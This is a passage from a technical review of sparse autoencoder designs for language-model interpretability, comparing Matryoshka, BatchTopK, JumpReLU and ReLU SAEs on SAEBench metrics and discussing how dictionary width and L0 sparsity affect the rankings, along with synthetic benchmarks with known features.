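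But the Matryoshka SAEs' lead is at L0 values where no architecture gets its best RAVEL scores. Scores generally rise with L0, and the highest come from SAEs with an L0 above 400, where Matryoshka SAEs no longer have a reliable advantage.

### A newer comparison at higher L0

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, retested BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on probing and RAVEL. Both were baselines for the team's own design, so the team had no obvious reason to prefer one over the other. They trained each SAE on 50 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using five random seeds. For probing, they used a different set of 113 tasks. They compared the designs at the best L0 tested for each, which was between 200 and 800.

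| Width | Probing accuracy, BatchTopK | Probing accuracy, Matryoshka | RAVEL, BatchTopK | RAVEL, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| 65k | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.737 |
| 131k | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.739 |
| 524k | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.743 |

The two designs tie on one-latent probing. Their accuracies differ by at most 0.002, and retraining the same design with a different seed typically changed its accuracy by 0.001 to 0.004. With five latents, BatchTopK matched the other design or beat it by up to 0.004.

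On RAVEL, BatchTopK scored higher than Matryoshka at every width from 65k up. The gap of 0.012 at 131k is several times the variation between seeds, so it is unlikely to be luck. But the BatchTopK SAEs had an L0 of 600 or 800 at these widths, while the Matryoshka SAEs had an L0 of 400. Vafaii and colleagues also tested 65k BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 400. These scored 0.740 and Matryoshka scored 0.737, a gap within the variation between seeds. Much of BatchTopK's lead at 65k therefore comes from using more latents per token.

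These results fit SAEBench's finding that Matryoshka SAEs are often not superior above an L0 of 200, but they don't cover the range where SAEBench found the advantage. They also show that, on these two metrics, the advantage disappears once each design can use the L0 that suits it. If 400 active latents per token is acceptable, these results give no reason to prefer a Matryoshka SAE. SAEBench's result is more relevant to someone who wants to read through the active latents on a token, since they will probably want far fewer than 400.

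The comparison may also understate what nesting can do. The Matryoshka SAEs had only three prefixes at most widths and two at 16k, and fewer prefixes make the design more like BatchTopK. Vafaii and colleagues also whitened the activations, rescaling them to have the same variance in every direction. Whitening changes what the SAE reconstructs and could affect the two designs differently.

The new design scored well above both BatchTopK and Matryoshka on RAVEL, with 0.814 at 65k and 0.827 at 524k. It has no encoder and instead finds the active latents for each input by repeated adjustment, which made training 12 to 14 times slower than for BatchTopK. Its lead shows that RAVEL scores can differ widely between methods, so an insensitive test doesn't fully explain the near-tie between BatchTopK and Matryoshka. One-latent probing provides no similar evidence, because the new design led by only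 0.004 at 65k.

Vafaii and colleagues also scored the JumpReLU SAEs from the first Gemma Scope. The 65k dictionary with an L0 of 297 reached 0.779 on probing and 0.749 on RAVEL, slightly above both BatchTopK and Matryoshka at that width. It was trained on 160 times as much data, with unwhitened activations, so these scores aren't evidence that JumpReLU is the better rule.

### Deleting a concept

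SCR and TPP measure how completely an SAE gathers a concept into a few latents. Both set the chosen latents to zero and check what a classifier can still detect. Karvonen and colleagues consider this stricter than steering, which pushes a latent to an unusual value, because steering a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even when many others also carry the concept. Setting latents to zero removes a concept only if nearly all the latents that carry it are included.

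For SCR, the test trains a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier can then distinguish professors from nurses partly by gender. The test finds the latents most associated with gender, deletes them, and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

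where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. With invented accuracies of 62%, 80% and 95%, the score is 18/33, or about 0.55. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions with gender as the unwanted cue, and four pairs of product categories with the sentiment of the review as the cue.

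TPP doesn't need biased data. The test trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. It deletes the latents most relevant to one class and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}\left(A_j - A_{i,j}\right) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\left(A_j - A_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the deletion of class $i$'s latents. If deleting each class's latents costs its own classifier 20 points and the others 2 points on average, the score is 0.18. (The SAEBench paper prints the differences the other way round, which would make good scores negative. This is presumably a slip, because it also describes high scores as good.)

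Matryoshka SAEs led on both SCR and TPP at an L0 between 40 and 200, with the 30–40% margin mentioned earlier on SCR. ReLU SAEs came last on both. Bussmann and colleagues also report that Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat all six other designs on these metrics. The first results, in December 2024, had already favoured Matryoshka SAEs on TPP at nearly every dictionary size. The reports therefore agree much more closely on SCR and TPP than on probing.

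The main results come from deleting 20 latents, about as many as a person could inspect by hand. This limit probably explains much of the Matryoshka advantage. Suppose gender contributes 10 units to a biased classifier's decisions. In one SAE, a general latent carries 8 units and 40 specific latents carry 0.05 each. Deleting the 20 largest contributors removes 8.95 units, or about 90%. In another SAE, absorption has moved most of the gender direction into specific latents, so the general latent carries 2 units and 80 specific latents carry 0.1 each. Deleting the 20 largest there removes only 3.9 units, or 39%.

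Deleting 500 latents would remove all 10 units from either SAE. In SAEBench, the relative performance of the designs was consistent when the test deleted 5 to 50 latents, but not when it deleted 500.

Bussmann and colleagues have more direct evidence that BatchTopK latents share more content than Matryoshka latents do. They trained a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first, using about four latents for each direction. If many decoder directions are combinations of the same few components, the second SAE should reconstruct them well. For the largest dictionaries, it explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones, so Matryoshka latents still share a good deal of content.

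Better reconstruction doesn't determine the results of these tests. Both typically add the SAE's original reconstruction error back after deleting the latents, so what the SAE failed to reproduce doesn't directly harm the classifier. This removes a disadvantage that Matryoshka SAEs would otherwise have. Adding the error back can also hurt an SAE with a large error, because any information about gender in the error survives the deletion.

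The SCR advantage didn't appear on Pythia-160M, possibly because that model represents the concepts more weakly. The evidence for it therefore comes from one layer of one language model.

### Describing latents in words

Automated interpretability replaces a human reader with a language model, GPT-4o mini in SAEBench. The model receives texts on which a latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description of what the latent responds to. In a second step, it receives the description and 14 unmarked texts, and predicts which texts activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents that are not dead.

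The scores tend to be close together partly because of how the test chooses its 14 texts. Two are texts on which the latent fires most strongly, two are sampled from texts on which it fires, favoring stronger activations, and ten are random. Most latents don't fire on most random texts, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about ten times out of 14, or 71%. Only the range from 71% to 100% is much use for judging the description. In the first tests of Matryoshka SAEs, all the dictionaries scored between 84% and 88%, a spread of about a seventh of that range.

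In those first tests, the early prefixes of Matryoshka SAEs were slightly more interpretable than BatchTopK SAEs of the same size, and the later groups of latents were somewhat less interpretable, though the differences may have been noise. In the later paper, Bussmann and colleagues report that the full 65k Matryoshka dictionaries are comparable to BatchTopK and more interpretable than many of the other designs. This is a modest improvement on the earlier result, but it doesn't show an advantage for nesting, since BatchTopK does about as well without it.

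Other researchers have also struggled to rank designs by automated interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues cite the gated SAE paper as one case where it showed no statistically significant differences. They also cite an August 2024 comparison from Anthropic, in which most designs did about equally well and all of them did better than the standard ReLU SAE. The metric does separate SAEs from cruder methods, since latents from the Gemma Scope SAEs scored much higher than individual neurons, PCA directions or coordinates of the residual stream.

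A further experiment suggests why interpretability scores are little help in choosing a design. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of the model with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model had only slightly higher interpretability scores but much higher probing and SCR scores. A latent that always fires on one particular word is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about that word. Latents can therefore be easy to describe without the SAE having found concepts that the model uses.

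### Unlearning dangerous biology

The unlearning test measures how well changing latents while a language model runs can remove one area of the model's knowledge. It selects 10 or 20 latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on ordinary Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these latents fires, the test replaces its activation with a negative value. A high score means the model fails multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology but still correctly answers questions on subjects such as geography and US history.

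Each SAE gets 16 attempts, which vary the number of latents, the threshold for selecting them and the negative value they are set to. The test discards any attempt that lowers the model's accuracy on the other subjects by more than about 1%, then uses the remaining attempt that lowers biology accuracy most. The score therefore reflects what an SAE can achieve after some tuning, and it partly depends on how well one of the 16 settings happens to suit that SAE.

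On unlearning, ReLU SAEs performed comparably to the other designs, though they did poorly on SCR and TPP. This makes sense if pushing a few important latents to negative values is enough to disrupt an answer. An SAE can then do well even if it spreads the knowledge over many latents, which SCR and TPP penalise. Unlearning isn't among the metrics on which Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs best.

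The evidence for this result is thin. Only one existing unlearning test set was usable, because Gemma 2 2B answers the questions in most of them too poorly to show whether it has forgotten anything. The choice of layer can also matter more than the choice of SAE. The first Gemma Scope SAEs scored close to zero at every width on the last layer tested, in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

### Who led and who trailed

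The table covers the 65k SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and all eight SAEBench metrics. The results are for an L0 between 40 and 200 unless the table gives another range.

| Metric | Matryoshka | BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated and p-annealing | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered (L0 below 100) | Fifth of seven | BatchTopK first, then TopK, JumpReLU and gated; p-annealing sixth | Last |
| Feature absorption | Best by a wide margin | In between, with p-annealing ahead of gated | Last |
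| k-sparse probing, one latent | Best or near best, by a small margin | Close behind | Best overall, but only at an L0 above 200 |
| RAVEL | Best | In between, hard to tell apart | Last |
| SCR | Best by a wide margin | In between, hard to tell apart | Last |
| TPP | Best | In between, hard to tell apart | Last |
| Automated interpretability | Among the best, level with BatchTopK | BatchTopK among the best, many others slightly lower | No clear deficit |
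| Unlearning | No clear lead | No clear leader | Comparable to the others |

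## Effects of dictionary width and sparsity level

Most of the rankings so far come from dictionaries of 65k latents with an L0 between 40 and 200. Both settings affect some designs' scores more than others. On the benchmark's web page, Karvonen and colleagues report that the advantages of Matryoshka SAEs are clearest at 65k latents and may shrink or vanish in narrower dictionaries. Above an L0 of 200, those advantages often disappear even at 65k.

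### From 4k to 65k latents

Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of 4k, 16k and 65k latents, averaging each design's scores at each width over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose with width in every design. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. With a fixed number of latents deleted, SCR scores fell with width in most designs but generally rose in Matryoshka SAEs.

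Bussmann and colleagues found similar results when they averaged over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. As width increased, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost all metrics, while the other designs often got worse.

Widening the dictionary improves reconstruction only modestly compared with raising L0. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that a JumpReLU SAE with 4k latents and an L0 of 19, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, preserved about 92.2% of the language model's performance. Quadrupling the width raised this to 93.9%, while roughly quadrupling the L0 instead, to 75, raised it to 97.0%. At an L0 of about 150, going from 4k to 16k latents added only 0.2 percentage points.

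Feature splitting probably explains why latents become both easier to describe and harder to use. A latent that fires only on commas is easier to describe accurately than one that fires on a broad, loosely defined set of tokens. But if the dictionary has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general, anyone who wants to find or remove punctuation must use all of them.

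A wider dictionary also uses part of its extra capacity to represent the same content again. Bussmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Leask and others in which doubling a dictionary's size left only a third of the larger dictionary's latents representing new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. In Bussmann and colleagues' own test, which reconstructs decoder directions from a small set of shared components, BatchTopK latents shared more content as the dictionary grew, while the amount that Matryoshka latents shared stayed roughly constant.

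Some of the improvement with width could also come from the nested loss having a larger first prefix. The standard Matryoshka recipe puts 1/32 of the latents in the first prefix, which is 2,048 latents in a 65k dictionary. If the 4k dictionaries used the same proportions, their first prefix had only 128 latents, and feature hedging should be severe in a prefix that narrow.

### Splitting or a fixed deletion budget

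The fall in SCR scores may have a simpler cause. The main version of the test deletes 20 latents whatever the size of the dictionary, which is about 0.5% of a 4k dictionary but only 0.03% of a 65k one. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues gave this as the reason why narrower SAEs did better when the test deleted only 10 latents. They also chose the best number of latents to delete for each SAE, up to 500, and still saw no clear advantage for wider SAEs.

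For the later paper, Karvonen and colleagues compared 16k and 65k dictionaries at budgets of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents. Across these budgets, designs without nesting still tended to get worse with width. The team concludes that the fixed budget isn't the whole explanation and that splitting or absorption probably leaves concepts poorly isolated in the wider dictionaries.

This test is helpful but not decisive, because each comparison deletes the same number of latents from both dictionaries. The share deleted from the 65k SAE is therefore always a quarter of the share deleted from the 16k SAE. A more direct test would delete equal shares, such as 5 latents from the 16k SAE and 20 from the 65k SAE. If the wider SAE still did worse, a smaller share of deletions couldn't be the reason.

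However, the share of the dictionary deleted shouldn't matter by itself, because latents unrelated to the unwanted cue don't affect the test. If 15 latents carried all the gender information in both dictionaries, 20 deletions would remove it equally well from both. A fixed number of deletions puts the wider SAE at a disadvantage only if gender is spread over more latents there, for example 60 instead of 15. The two explanations therefore overlap, since splitting spreads the concept over more latents and a small number of deletions then misses some of them. Someone who must inspect each latent before deleting it can also delete only a few, which is a reason to take the fall in SCR seriously even if more deletions would reduce it.

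ReLU SAEs are an exception to the general trend. SAEBench describes Matryoshka in its text as the only architecture that improves on disentanglement with scale. But according to the caption of its chart comparing deletion budgets, the SCR scores of both Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs improved from 16k to 65k. The two statements cover slightly different ranges of width, so both may be correct for their own charts.

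The ReLU SAEs' SCR scores also improved with width, although they started lowest and were still lowest at 65k. This weakens the explanation that splitting lowers SCR in wider dictionaries, because ReLU SAEs have no nested loss and the most absorption of any design, so their scores should have fallen too. Nesting therefore isn't necessary for SCR to improve with width, although only Matryoshka SAEs combined that improvement with high scores.

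### Equal tokens, unequal compute

Every SAE in the suite trained on 500 million tokens. Compute per token grows in proportion to dictionary width, so a 65k SAE used about 16 times as much compute as a 4k SAE of the same design. The comparison therefore shows the effect of increasing width and compute together. It doesn't show which width is best for a fixed compute budget, because the 4k SAE could have trained on about 8 billion tokens with the compute used for the 65k SAE.

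This could exaggerate how much width improves loss recovered and interpretability, but probably only slightly, because many scores for the 16k SAEs improved only slowly after the first 50 million tokens.

Stopping training at 500 million tokens is unlikely to explain the widest dictionaries' poor absorption scores. In the December results, absorption increased with training time, so training the 65k SAEs for longer would probably have made their absorption worse. There is no similar evidence for SCR.

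### Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents

Karvonen and colleagues followed these trends to much greater widths using the first Gemma Scope suite. They scored its JumpReLU SAEs with 16k to 1 million latents at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. On both models, loss recovered and automated interpretability kept improving with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

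This is good evidence that the trade-off isn't specific to the SAEBench training recipe or to one layer of one model. But all the SAEs in the series use JumpReLU, so we can't tell from them whether the trend for Matryoshka SAEs would also continue to a million latents. They also can't be compared fairly with SAEBench's own SAEs, because they were trained for much longer and on different data.

The effect of dictionary width on k-sparse probing also depends on the layer. In the December results for Gemma 2 2B, wider dictionaries were strictly worse in early layers, but results were mixed in later ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the more abstract features in later layers. The main SAEBench comparison uses only layer 12 of 26, so its finding that width has little effect on probing may not hold at other depths.

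### Different tasks prefer different L0 values

No single L0 is best for every metric. A lower L0 often makes latents easier to describe, while a higher L0 reduces absorption and improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores. Probing and SCR scores sometimes peak at intermediate L0 values, and the best SCR scores usually come from SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200.

Some of these effects follow from how SAEs work. Using more latents per token improves reconstruction and reduces the sparsity pressure that causes absorption. But a latent that fires more often is likely to fire in more varied contexts, which are harder to describe briefly.

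Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise. This is a judgement about how to balance the metrics, since they don't combine the scores. In December they had concluded that no combination of width and L0 did well on everything. They were more optimistic after adding Matryoshka SAEs, because these had no such penalty for width, and suggested that a large one with an L0 of 50 to 150 might do well across a range of tasks.

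TPP and RAVEL scores were unexpectedly best at an L0 above 400, far outside the usual range. The effect was strongest for TPP but absent for SCR, a closely related test. One tentative explanation is that an SAE with few active latents has to represent several concepts with each one. For example, it might use one latent for red triangles instead of separate latents for red and for triangles. Deleting that latent to remove "red" would also damage the classifier for "triangle", which would lower the TPP score.

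This explanation doesn't account for SCR. For RAVEL, better reconstruction may also contribute, because that test doesn't add the reconstruction error back.

A high L0 has drawbacks that these metrics don't show. The activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so an SAE with an L0 of 640 uses more than a quarter as many latents as there are dimensions. On a small chess model with 512 dimensions, Bussmann and colleagues found that every design did best at an L0 below about 150. Matryoshka SAEs performed about as well as the others up to that point and somewhat worse above it. They suggest that 150 is a large share of such a small model's capacity, so an L0 that suits one model may be too high for another.

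SAEs with a higher L0 can also be less reproducible. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries that differ only in their random training seed. The figures below are for BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with four latents per activation dimension. An agreement score of 1 means the dictionaries match perfectly.

| L0 | Share of variance explained | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
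| 64 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

As L0 increased, reconstruction improved but agreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds fell. Doubling the width had a much smaller effect, lowering agreement for BatchTopK SAEs from 0.78 to 0.76 at an L0 of 64. At the larger width and the same L0, Matryoshka SAEs scored only 0.64, so their latents depended more on the random seed than BatchTopK latents did.

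### The argument for a correct L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that an SAE will learn latents that mix features together if its L0 differs from the true average number of features per token. If so, L0 is not a free choice between sparsity and reconstruction, though SAE comparisons usually treat it as one.

The first experiment uses artificial data with five known features whose directions are perpendicular to each other. Each feature is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learns all five directions correctly. But when an SAE that already has the correct directions is trained with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each take on some of the first feature's direction. If the correlation is negative,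 they take on a negative amount of it, and if there is no correlation, the directions don't mix.

Negative correlation is more worrying for language models, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

A small example adapted from their proof shows why training favours mixing. Suppose feature 1 appears alone on 40% of tokens, features 1 and 2 appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. Both have strength 1, and their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token, and a latent's activation is the dot product of the token's vector with the latent's direction.

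| Directions of the two latents | Error on feature 1 alone | Error on both features | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$, scaled to length 1, and $f_2$ | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, scaled to length 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary has the largest error in the table because it must leave out one feature whenever both are present. The second row is the mixture that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use as their example. The SAE can reach an even lower error by keeping a clean latent for feature 1 and using the other for the combination. The last row shows that this gives perfect reconstruction, although no latent represents feature 2.

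Their more general theorem covers any number of features. Suppose feature $j$ is present on some tokens where its latent misses the cut, while the latent for feature $i$ fires. Tilt the direction of latent $i$ slightly towards $f_j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The average error $E$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2 \, P(A) \; \mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

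where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present but left out, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The rate is negative, so a small tilt always reduces the error. With both strengths equal to 1, a tilt of 0.1 saves about 0.20 on each token where feature $j$ was left out. It costs only about 0.01 on tokens where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is absent. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

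The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. It predicts mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. The predicted mixing is always positive because both strengths are positive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that negative correlation reverses the sign, but the formula doesn't imply this. The mismatch probably arises because the theorem omits the SAE's bias terms. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a feature that the latents leave out. Latent $i$ then helps only by indicating whether feature $j$ is above or below its average, which depends on their correlation.

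### What happens above and below it

A larger artificial dataset has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. A BatchTopK SAE with 50 latents recovers the features when its L0 is also 11. When its L0 is 5, every latent mixes features. When its L0 is 18, some latents mix features but many are still correct, so setting L0 too high does less harm than setting it too low.

An SAE also recovers more easily from a starting L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE whose L0 began at 20 and fell gradually to 11, and it learned the correct features. When the L0 began at 2 and rose to 11, the SAE still had many wrong latents at the end.

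At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. On a chart of reconstruction against L0, the correct dictionary would therefore rank well below the incorrect, trained one. When L0 is too low, a design could do worse on the sparsity-fidelity frontier because its latents are more accurate. This is a stronger objection to using the frontier to rank architectures than the observation that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents.

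Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately than BatchTopK SAEs at low L0 but score better on concept metrics, as one would expect if their latents were closer to the true features. But worse reconstruction can also come without better latents, as seems to be the case for ReLU SAEs.

### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions should overlap more. They measure this with the average overlap between all pairs of the $M$ decoder directions:

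$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

On the artificial data, this quantity was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The JumpReLU SAEs also tended to reach an L0 close to the true value across a wide range of penalty strengths.

The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on a separate benchmark of more than 100 probing tasks peaked around the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which SAEBench also uses, they estimated the correct L0 to be 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they checked on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100.

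This agreement between two measures is the best evidence that the problem carries over to language models, but it doesn't establish the correct L0 exactly. At the first layer of Gemma 2 2B that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, the overlap stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0, with its minimum somewhere in that range. They recommend the overlap measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values. They tested only a few layers and assumed that each feature has a single direction. A probing classifier can also combine several latents, so probing performance may not peak at the L0 where individual latents are cleanest.

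Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate is above the L0 of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for the same layer, partly because the two groups have different aims. Karvonen and colleagues give weight to automated interpretability, which tends to be higher for sparser codes, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want latents that match the model's features. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, some latents with good descriptions at an L0 of 50 also contain traces of other features that the descriptions leave out.

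SAEBench's results partly support the higher figure. Latents that mix concepts should make it harder to edit or delete one concept without affecting another, so RAVEL and TPP scores should improve as L0 rises to the right value. They do, but they keep improving above an L0 of 400, well past 250. Either these scores depend on something besides correct latents, or no single L0 is right for every latent.

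In *Beyond SAEs*, dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed more at an L0 of 32 than at 128. This doesn't establish that the lower L0 is better, because the shared latents could be incorrect. The mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe depends on correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, so two SAEs could learn the same mixtures.

### BatchTopK and JumpReLU at high L0

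Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion training tokens. At low L0, the two designs behaved similarly, with overlapping directions and poor probing results. At high L0, the overlap rose much more in the BatchTopK SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAEs did much better on probing.

A likely reason is that BatchTopK applies a single cut-off to all latents. In a BatchTopK SAE, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed, so the cut-off may have been too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU's per-latent thresholds varied more at higher L0, which fits this explanation.

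However, the two designs differed in training as well as in their activation rule. The JumpReLU SAEs used a training recipe from Anthropic in which the threshold's gradient also reaches the encoder weights, unlike in the original JumpReLU design. In BatchTopK training, the cut-off receives no gradient. The result may therefore be due as much to this recipe as to having separate thresholds, and it doesn't necessarily apply to the JumpReLU SAEs in SAEBench.

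### Width changes the right L0

The best L0 also depends on the width of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the data with 50 features. An SAE this small can't represent every feature, so it should ideally learn the 25 most common ones, of which 7.6 are present on average. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6 rather than 11, although they still contained parts of the missing features because of hedging.

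SAEBench holds L0 roughly constant as dictionaries grow, which complicates its comparison of widths. A wide dictionary has room for more of the features present on each token, so it should have a higher L0 than a narrow one. If an L0 of 40 is too low for a 4k dictionary, it is even further below the right value for a 65k one. Some of the apparent harm from width could therefore come from keeping L0 fixed. Comparing the widths with each at its own best L0 would test this.

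For a single design, the gap between target and actual L0 may also vary with dictionary width. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, the JumpReLU SAEs grouped at an L0 of about 160 had actual values of 155 at a width of 4k, 150 at 16k and 125 at 65k. The widest dictionary had the fewest active latents, so comparing widths within this group would understate its advantage in reconstruction.

### How one L0 can pick the wrong winner

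Because each design has its own best L0, a comparison at a single L0 can favour either of two designs. Suppose two designs have the following invented probing accuracies:

| L0 | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 160 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 320 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Comparing designs A and B at an L0 of 80 would put A ahead by 0.04, while comparing them at 320 would put B ahead by the same amount. When each design is compared at its best L0, B leads by only 0.01. A is still the better choice for someone who wants to read all the active latents on a token, because B needs four times as many for that small advantage.

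In SAEBench's one-latent probing results, Matryoshka SAEs lead below an L0 of 200 and ReLU SAEs lead above it, so their ranking depends on the sparsity level at which they are compared. The differences on this metric are small, but the same problem could affect any metric on which the architectures' curves cross.

The choice of L0 often depends on which SAEs are already public. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a new design and compares it with existing SAEs, matching it to the JumpReLU SAE with the closest L0. The only Matryoshka SAE available had 32k latents and an L0 of 40. The 16k versions of the new design had L0 values from 40 to 320, and the one at 320 always did best on the probing benchmark SAE Probes. On SAEBench it was among the best but not always first. A comparison with the Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 40 therefore can't show which design would probe better at 320.

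## Comparisons where the true features are known

Researchers can check directly whether an SAE's latents and its L0 are correct if they generate the activations themselves. They choose the feature directions, decide which features are present in each sample, and add those features' directions to get an activation vector. After training an SAE on these vectors, they can compare its decoder directions with the true directions, and check whether its latents fire on the samples where the matching features are present.

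### A toy hierarchy and a chess model

Bussmann and colleagues first tested nesting on 20 features arranged in a tree, where a feature could be present only if its parent was. The vectors had 20 dimensions, enough to represent the features without overlap. They trained a ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each. In the ReLU SAE, the latent for a parent feature stayed off when one of the feature's children was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, it still fired, and the decoder directions closely matched the true ones, apart from slight traces of other features. This shows that nesting can prevent absorption. But Bussmann and colleagues designed the data to cause absorption, so the result doesn't show how much nesting would help on other data.

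In board games, we know some of the features a trained network should learn. A model trained only on the moves of chess or Othello games has to keep track of the board, and the rules give a list of properties to look for, such as a knight on a particular square. Shi and colleagues describe two scores based on these properties, which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues proposed in 2024. Coverage measures how well single latents classify the properties. For each property, board reconstruction finds the latents for which the property is present at least 95% of the time when they fire, and predicts the property in new games whenever any of them fires.

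| Method, on chess | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The SAEs found information that the model had learned, but much less than the probes did. Bussmann and colleagues used these scores for the chess comparison mentioned earlier and found no significant difference at low L0 between Matryoshka SAEs and the ReLU, p-annealing, gated and TopK designs.

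Board reconstruction wouldn't reveal much of an advantage for Matryoshka SAEs, because its scoring rule combines latents. If a general latent misses some cases and specific latents cover them, absorption barely lowers the score. Coverage does depend on single latents, but Matryoshka SAEs had no lead there either, possibly because few of the listed properties are special cases of others. A knight on one square doesn't imply a knight on another, so there may be little absorption for nesting to prevent.

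### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to be much larger than a toy problem and closer to what people expect of a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The directions start out random, and a short optimisation then reduces their overlap. The similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{D}}$$

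for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions. The number of features has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features crowd one another about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

For each sample, the generator draws one normally distributed number $g_i$ per feature. Feature $i$ is present if

$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

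where $p_i$ is how often the feature should occur and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A feature that should occur in 5% of samples needs a draw above about 1.64. The draws are weakly correlated, which makes some features occur together more often than chance would. Frequencies fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

The generator then applies the hierarchy, which consists of 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. That gives 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total, about two thirds of all the features. The generator removes any feature whose parent is absent. If several children of the same parent are present, it keeps one at random, so that siblings are mutually exclusive, as "dog" and "bird" are for an animal. It raises the children's initial probabilities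 to compensate for these removals.

Each sample contains 34 features on average. Most features have an average strength between 4 and 5 when present, and a child feature is stronger when its parent is stronger. The activation is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant.

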